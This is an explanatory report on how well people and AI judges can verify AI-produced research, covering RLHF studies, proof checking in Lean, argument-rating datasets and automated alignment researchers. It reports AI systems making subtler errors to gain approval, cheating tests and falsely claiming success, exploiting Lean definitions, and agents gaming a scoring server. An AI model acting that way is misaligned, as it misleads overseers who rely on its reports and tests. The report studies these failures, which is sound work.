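Reviewers miss many errors even when people wrote the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarises controlled trials, mostly in medicine, in which researchers planted errors in manuscripts. Peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and training the reviewers helped little.

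### How approval can rise while correctness stays the same

AI companies often train models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the main model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

A model can earn better ratings by being right more often or by making mistakes that raters don't notice. Training on these ratings reduces the mistakes that raters catch, but it rewards the ones they miss just as it rewards correct answers. If a task is too hard for the model to get right, making subtler mistakes may be the easiest way to earn a higher rating. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

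The following numbers are invented, to illustrate the effect. A model produces 100 pieces of work, of which 30 are flawed. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound work throughout, but training makes the flaws subtler, so they catch fewer of them:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed outputs | 30 | 30 |
| Share of flaws that reviewers catch | 60% | 36% |
| Flawed outputs approved | 12 | 19 |
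| Sound outputs approved | 63 | 63 |
| Approval rate | 75% | 82% |
| Flawed share of approved work | 16% | 23% |

The model is no better than before, but its manager sees only that approval has risen from 75% to 82%. If the manager assumes that reviewers still catch 60% of flaws, they will infer from the new approval rate that only about 16% of the model's work is flawed, when the true figure is 30%. They will also infer that only 8% of the approved work is flawed, when the true figure is 23%.

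In general, if a share f of the work is flawed, reviewers catch a share c of the flaws, and they approve a share a of the sound work, then

flawed share of approved work = f(1 − c) ÷ [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)a]

With a catch rate of 30%, which is typical of the peer review trials, a quarter of the approved work in this example would be flawed.

### The 2024 experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both models were small, with seven billion parameters.

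The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The people judging answers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

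Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers.

| Task | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6 points | 43% to 59% | 41% to 65% |
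| Questions, general reward | 9 points | 41% to 48% | 47% to 70% |
| Programming | 14 points | 31% to 46% | 30% to 48% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the top row, reviewers went from catching 59% of wrong answers to 35%, close to the catch rates in the invented example, and ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

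The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes either. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. In one case, the reviewer accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58%. The trained model's code was also harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

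When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead of a proxy for approval, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This supports the idea that errors become convincing because the reward does not reliably match correctness.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not tell whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only the start of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so it could learn little except how to sound right. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

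Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran one of the three setups with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of correctness. Wen and colleagues told them that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real reviewers also have limited information.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading on tasks like these. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll didn't repeat the human part of the study, so they haven't shown that the reviewers' errors were miscounted. People did accept more wrong answers from a model whose training could reward only how convincing it was. That kind of training is an avoidable mistake for reading comprehension, but it may be hard to avoid for tasks where raters can't reliably recognise a right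 answer even with all the information.

### Tests on newer models

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found a similar effect, although the judge saw the full question and the full written solution. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

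They also tried a critic, which argued to the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for many more training steps. Training directly on the known answers gave 77.3%. But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote much longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

Compared with the 2024 experiment, this is better evidence that training for approval can make a model less accurate on a task it can learn. But the judge was an AI model, and people have different weaknesses.

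Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people. They recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Different groups saw different explanations:

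| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People accepted about half of the wrong answers, regardless of what they were shown. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They may be right, but each acceptance rate for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance.

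People judged answers less accurately when they rated the model's full reasoning as helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they rated the reasoning as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% of them correctly.

A researcher reviewing work in their own field should do better than a school leaver facing a problem they can't solve. When participants in the group that saw no explanation said they already knew the answer, they judged correctly 80% of the time. But the explanations came from older models, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and newer models may be more persuasive.

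Experts make these mistakes too. Feldman and Karbasi (2025) documented compelling but false proofs by a language model. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) mention a proof attempt from First Proof, an earlier OpenAI exercise. The proof at first seemed likely to be correct, but experts and others later found fault with it, and OpenAI reassessed it. These are individual cases, so they can't show how often experts accept wrong proofs.

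AI reviewers share blind spots too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 study in which nine AI judges made so many of the same mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

None of these experiments measures how often experts accept wrong work from late-2026 models when they have hours to check it. A company would need to know that rate before relying on its own researchers' approval.

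### False claims of success

A busy reviewer may read only the agent's summary of what it did. In 2026 system cards, Anthropic and OpenAI reported how their models behaved on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The figures are not comparable, because a model can cheat on a test without claiming success. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, because the only honest result is to report failure. Both companies have since released newer models.

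Agents also wrongly report success on feasible tasks. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows, each with several stages and several files to deliver. Agents fully completed 3% to 21% of them, depending on the model and the software around it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 75.5% of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

Suppose an agent completes 21% of its tasks and correctly reports success each time, but also reports success on 75.5% of the tasks it fails. Only about one in four of its success reports is true, which is only slightly better than the 21% a reviewer would expect without the report.

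The failed runs had often got most of the work right, so many of these messages were exaggerations rather than inventions. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a study of an AI system for astrophysics, reports a worse case. All five runs on data from the galaxy NGC 3198 finished, but they scored 0.05 for agreement with published values, compared with 0.97 on a similar task on supernovae. The system did not make its errors clear on either task.

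### Passing the tests and finishing the work

Automatic tests don't depend on the agent's own account of its work, but they cover only what their designers thought to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be unusable because nobody can maintain it or it breaks something that no test covers.

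Part of the difference arises because an agent must get every part of a workflow right to complete it. Average scores in *FrontierChallenge* ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, but no agent fully completed more than 21% of the workflows. If an agent gets each part of a ten-part job right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will average 85 out of 100 but complete only about 20% of such jobs.

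Such an agent still saves a researcher a lot of time if the bad parts are easy to spot, but much less if the researcher has to check all ten.

Automatic scores also need some human checking. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual review to flag runs where an agent may have earned its score without doing the task properly. Several people then examine the flagged runs before METR publishes a result.

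### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs avoid the problem of persuasion almost entirely. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a small program checks that every step of a proof follows logically. How well the argument is explained doesn't affect the check, so training a model to be more convincing does not help a false proof pass.

Even a small share of errors can greatly limit how much AI output people can use. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) considers an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers, one of which is flawed. A mathematician who wanted to build on them would have to check all 100, which might take nearly as long as writing them. Ten papers with formal proofs could be more useful than the 100.

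In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising the proof and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, but the Lean check established that the formal theorem was true, whether or not anyone found the report convincing.

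Human reviewers can also reject sound work. OpenAI had announced ten other results in August, all with formal proofs in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of them for which a human was accountable, and found no confirmed, substantive error in any main result. One early audit reported an error because the reviewer was working from text extracted from a PDF. The extraction had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the original was correct.

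### What the checker leaves to people

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one they wanted. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than two is true, because there are none. In one formalisation from the physics of gases and plasmas, a human reviewer found that a statement Lean had accepted was true only because a class of functions it referred to contained nothing but the zero function.

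AI agents can exploit this gap. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 experiment in which agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Placeholders are easy to find because Lean can list every assumption behind a proof. A misleading definition doesn't appear on that list, because it changes what the theorem means.

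Even specialists find it hard to state a theorem correctly. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. After they had reviewed each one in depth, audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven others, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

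Experts had approved 11 subtly wrong statements out of 50 (22%), although people, not AI, had written them. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements has also needed 511 corrections of this kind. A wrong statement can waste a lot of effort, because AI systems may go on to prove it. By October, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements.

Checking a statement is still much less work than checking a proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. AI can help with this without relying on persuasion. Browning and colleagues invited the models to look for simple disproofs of the statements. If Lean accepts a disproof of what should be a published theorem, either the statement or the paper is wrong, and a mathematician can look for the cause.

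Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important, or whether it justifies the accompanying announcement. For one of OpenAI's ten results, a lower bound for computing a quantity called the permanent, reviewers thought the proof was very likely correct. Their main reservation was about credit, because the proof relied on established methods and the paper needed to separate its new result from them.

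## Can experts recognise good conceptual work by AI?

A mathematician who distrusts an AI's proof can ask for a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. But a safety researcher reading an AI's essay on what honesty tests show about a model has to weigh the argument, because no program can show that the essay is wrong, and perhaps no experiment can either.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) calls a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the right answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, a proof can show that a set of rules for voting systems is inconsistent, but it can't show that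 the rules capture what people mean by a fair election.

### Agreement, coherence and later success

The usual substitute for an answer key is agreement among experts, and experts don't always agree much. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested language models on a traditional exercise in philosophy, which is to propose a definition, find a case that breaks it and then repair the definition. Five people and Claude Opus each judged whether 60 of the counterexamples were valid. The study measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which leaves out the agreement one would expect from chance:

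κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs of judges. If two judges each accept half of the counterexamples, they will agree on half of them by chance, so these values would mean agreeing on 55% to 69% of them.

Opus agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but it was much more lenient. It accepted about 56% of the counterexamples, compared with about 28% for the average person. Opus and a person differed on 108 of the 300 judgements, and Opus had accepted the counterexample in 96 of those.

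Other experts have agreed much more closely. Pruś (2026), in *Jak krytycznie analizować argumenty?*, a Polish book on how to analyse arguments, reports that more than a hundred scholars of argumentation gave strikingly similar ratings to the same ten arguments, despite clear differences in worldview. They combined several methods, often by intuition, and some couldn't name any method. According to the book's description, even those who couldn't name one judged the arguments correctly. But without an answer key, the main evidence for this is their colleagues' similar ratings, and people with similar training can share a mistake, as physicists once did about the aether.

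Judges can also check whether the work is coherent. This catches contradictions, but a consistent argument can start from a false premise, and an AI can make a weak idea consistent by adding qualifications. The definitions in *The Counterexample Game* grew nine times longer. A definition with a separate exception for every known counterexample may explain very little about the concept.

Later success is a more independent test than either of these, since the judges don't decide the outcome. But it can take years, and it depends on more than the quality of the idea. A good framing may have little influence because nobody well known takes it up, and a bad one may attract hundreds of follow-up papers. For arguments about very powerful AI, the evidence might also come too late to be useful. Cooper makes the related point that many of the tasks AI would need to do to help manage AI risk have no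 practical way of getting feedback from experiments.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested how well experts can judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. They had 49 specialists in language processing write ideas and a language model generate others on the same topics. Then 79 specialists reviewed the ideas without knowing which were the AI's. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with averages of 5.64 and 4.84 on a ten-point scale, but slightly less feasible.

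In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received one of the ideas at random, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Reviewers then rated these projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

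The first reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, even though they were experts and nobody had told them which to favour. Novelty scores fell too, and since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new, reviewers seem to have noticed things in a finished project that they had missed in a proposal.

The ideas came from a 2024 model, and 43 projects is a small sample, so the size of the drop probably doesn't apply to current systems. But these ideas were relatively easy to judge, because someone could try them in a few weeks. The ratings changed after the ideas had been tried, whereas reviewers of a purely conceptual argument only ever see the proposal.

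### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues try to get around the lack of known correct answers by asking experts to rate arguments rather than conclusions. Philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and opponents can often agree that an objection is serious. Agreement is easier when they know the context. For example, an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is reasonable if a defender of utilitarianism hasn't considered the problem, but nearly irrelevant if they have explicitly limited the theory to finite cases.

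Their dataset, which METR calls LMCA (for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), originally contained 951 critiques of 442 position texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on the claims that the critique attacks
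- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness, or how much of the critique is true
- clarity
- dead weight, or how much of the critique is beside the point
- whether it sticks to a single issue
- overall quality.

Multiplying centrality by strength estimates how far the critique refutes the whole position. Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on this product, because the split between centrality and strength is often arbitrary. For example, if a critique shows that a voting system fails an unimportant test, one rater may call it a strong attack on a minor claim and another a weak attack on a major one.

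One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is an ordinary fact, so the objection fails even though it sounds right. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

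A better critique of the same argument attacks the second premise. To claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is partly to claim that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques are clear, relevant and confident, so a reviewer who skimmed them could easily approve the wrong one.

### How far the raters agreed

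Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, and four others rated between 25 and 130 each. To compare two raters, Cooper and colleagues take the gap between their scores on each scale and combine the gaps:

difference = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term on the right is the size of the gap on that scale, so a difference of 0 means identical ratings. If the first rater finds a critique too unclear to follow, the formula uses only the gaps in clarity and overall quality.

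The same measure shows how closely GPT-5, the best model at the time, matched Cooper's first ratings:

| Second rater | Critiques compared | Expert's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, but they were far from unanimous. In a separate test, four of them rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of these. They then spent seven to eight hours meeting to discuss their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

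Before the discussion, each rater differed from the group's eventual average by between 0.081 and 0.127 on average. Afterwards, the range was 0.058 to 0.069. Some of the improvement didn't require discussion. When Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, her average difference fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult the best AI judges while rechecking, but felt that they added little to the benefit of looking again. Much of the initial disagreement therefore seems to have come from hasty reading, which a company could reduce by paying for a second careful review.

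Some disagreements remained. One position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. A critique of it was that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts gave this critique overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, because they disagreed about whether the position had already accounted for the loss of that choice. In another case, about whether poverty makes people less free, the raters disagreed about how convincing a thought experiment was.

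Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments makes judgements much less subjective but can't eliminate subjectivity. That seems right for these raters, who in one case agreed closely on how strong a critique was despite disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct. But they are a small group who work on similar questions, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have disagreed more about basic intuitions. The comparison with the group average also slightly favours the experts over GPT-5, because that average includes each expert's own final rating.

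The raters did not know who had written each critique, except for some early ones, but they could often tell when a language model had written one. Models' critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the team wrote were almost always strong. An AI judge could therefore score well by recognising a writing style without following the argument. Some model-written critiques were also hard to score because they seemed to make a good point by accident, and the next few sentences showed that the model hadn't understood it.

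### How well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two critiques of the same position was better. If a model put a pair in the wrong order, its loss was the gap between the expert's two scores. If it rated them equally, the loss was half that gap. So the loss was only 0.02 for misordering critiques that the expert had scored at 0.45 and 0.43, but 0.9 for preferring a critique scored at 0.05 to one scored at 0.95.

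GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.158 for GPT-3.5 and 0.173 for random guessing. Guessing puts about half of pairs in the wrong order, so GPT-5's loss corresponds to an error rate of about 23%, with large mistakes counting for more. Models that were better at other tasks also tended to be better at this one.

Longer reasoning before answering made little difference, though. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and neither change was clearly more than noise. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies mostly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If the guess is right, gains on checkable work could be a poor guide to gains on conceptual work. The models tested were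 from 2025, and the newest ones may be different.

LMCA has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 ratings by experts, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. There are only 679 more ratings than arguments, so at least 782 of the arguments, more than half, must have been rated by only one expert.

Epoch AI reports a model's score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. This measures whether the model ranks arguments in the right order and spaces them sensibly, but not whether its standards are high enough. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to arguments that experts score at 0, gives 0.75 to those they score at 0.5, and agrees about those they score at 1. Its correlation would be perfect, but a company that accepted everything the model rated 0.5 or higher would accept every argument the experts scored at 0. Opus's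 leniency about counterexamples suggests that this problem could arise in practice.

LMCA is one of three benchmarks in a Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations where a model interacts with near copies of itself or someone can predict its behaviour. These questions have an answer key, but Oesterheld wrote most of them and Cooper checked them all. A high score on the index would therefore depend a good deal on agreeing with these two people.

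The LMCA team has also trained models to judge arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to do this, and suggests using the method to build reward models. That could help a lot, because a good human rating takes 5 to 15 minutes even for a short critique. But training another model to satisfy such a judge would also reward any argument that fools it. When a model learned to fool an AI judge of mathematics solutions, checking against the known answers exposed the problem. With conceptual arguments, researchers would have to rely on fresh ratings from experts, who might be fooled by the same arguments.

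### Research judgement in longer tasks

Recognising a good objection to a short text is a small part of conceptual research. Researchers also have to choose a question, decide what would count as an answer and work out what their results mean. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do, including planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the criteria. They may have done less than 65% of the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone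 could run.

An error of interpretation can look like a discovery. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, and a reviewer had to ask why the runs had failed.

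In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's public model improved by 17 points within weeks, so the failures may not last long. Two Claude models already did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

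In research tasks, the models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, stopped after their first attempt and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. This is a problem for using AI agents to screen AI-written research, since the screening model may be biased towards the work it is supposed to filter.

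Hand grading also has limits. Epoch's staff know what good work looks like in their jobs, and anyone can see many of the flaws, such as a cluttered chart. They would find it harder to grade a new argument about a problem that nobody at Epoch had solved.

METR has seen a similar contrast between hard technical tasks and open-ended ones. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

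METR added conceptual tasks to its tests later in the year. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on LMCA and Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) also used LMCA as one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. A good LMCA score would show that a model judges arguments much as the experts do, but not that it could come up with a useful argument itself.

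METR's most recent conclusions are firmest for work with checkable answers. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on "verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on the model's strong performance at speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

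*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons for public models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so progress isn't limited to mathematics and code. But a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks can't be converted into a horizon for conceptual research. Estimating that horizon would require someone to decide which attempts at conceptual research had succeeded.

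### Has anyone measured uplift on conceptual alignment research?

No published trial appears to have measured how much more researchers achieve in conceptual alignment work when they use AI. The 2025 developer trial excluded even design discussions about software. LMCA compares people's ratings with models' ratings, but doesn't compare research done with and without AI. Epoch compares AI working alone with an employee's standard, which doesn't show how much AI would help an employee.

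The remaining evidence is anecdotes from researchers. In one, a researcher interested in how advertising could corrupt chatbots gave two papers to an automated research assistant and received four complete new papers about 30 minutes later. The researcher found them well reasoned, though imperfect, and then generated many more on alignment. Some of these had assumptions that didn't hold up or conclusions that didn't follow, but the researcher thought that on average they still had some value, as work that might not otherwise have been done.

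The central formula of one paper gives the condition for a chatbot to steer a user towards a less informative but more profitable search:

ΔV ≤ w × ΔB

Here ΔV is what the user loses, ΔB is the extra revenue and w is the weight the chatbot gives to revenue. If the chatbot picks the search that maximises user value plus w times revenue, the formula follows in one line. It is correct, but it means little more than that a chatbot will sacrifice users' interests when it values the extra revenue more than what they lose. The rest of the paper might contain something less obvious, and the researcher admits that you would have to read it to find out whether the formula is true or useful.

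Reading takes most of the time. If an expert needs two hours to review each paper properly, half an hour of generating papers creates a full day of reviewing. The researcher suggests having voters and a committee, made up of people or AI, select the best papers. An AI committee would be much faster, but someone would still need to know how often it picks papers that are right over ones that merely read well.

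## What have AI agents achieved in alignment research?

AI agents have made measurable progress in alignment research when researchers gave them a problem and a score to raise. Two Anthropic studies reported large gains in 2026, and the alignment team at Arcadia Impact examined what its own agents did in three such projects. In each case, the agents worked by hill-climbing, trying many changes and keeping those that improved the score. Nobody compared researchers with and without agents, so we can't calculate an uplift figure from this work.

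### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem early by using a small model in place of the people. The small, "weak" model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a larger, "strong" model learns from the labels. The strong model might copy the mistakes, but it may already have learned much of what it needs in earlier training, in which case even poor labels could be enough to bring that out.

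Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model gets 70% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

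In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The weak and strong models had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The models' task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents could try any method and shared their findings on a forum. They did not have the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

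Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. In the example above, those PGRs would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The human result was not very hard to beat. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. One of the agents' simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. One of the four methods the researchers tuned also trained on confident labels, so the researchers might well have scored above 0.23 with more time.

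The study doesn't show how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, with or without AI, so dividing 0.97 by 0.23 doesn't show that agents gave a fourfold uplift.

### How far the methods held up

The agents' score of 0.97 came from examples they had not used for training, but they could ask for a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the score may therefore be luck.

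Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a better test, in which researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether mathematics answers and computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the method. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the strong model's guesses it relied on were much less accurate.

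The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's own preferences well enough, and they had tried only one simple way to do it.

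Some agents tried to game the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They found shortcuts in the data, took advantage of the unlimited scoring, or got the answers without using the weak model. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game. But when they closed one loophole, agents often found another. A high PGR from an entry that gamed the scoring would not show that anyone had learned how to train a strong model with a weak teacher.

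The tests on mathematics and code confirm that the best method works beyond the task on which agents found it, at least for this pair of small models. How far this result applies to people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves is a matter of judgement, and a higher PGR can't resolve two doubts about it. Burns and colleagues point out that future systems may be very good at imitating human mistakes, while today's strong models have had little training in imitating weak ones. Today's models were also trained on plenty of human-level work, so the ability to match it may be unusually easy to bring out.

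Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. It hopes a general solution would help train agents to judge fuzzier research. The Sonnet 4 result suggests such a solution is still some way off.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study dealt with bad behaviour that existing benchmarks measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such failures, one at a time. Five agents shared each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring.

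The agents could change the training method, the training data and how the model produced its answers. They could not use benchmark data or train the model on a stronger model's output. A separate AI monitor read each method's code before it ran. Agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its score, so they couldn't invent the reasoning afterwards.

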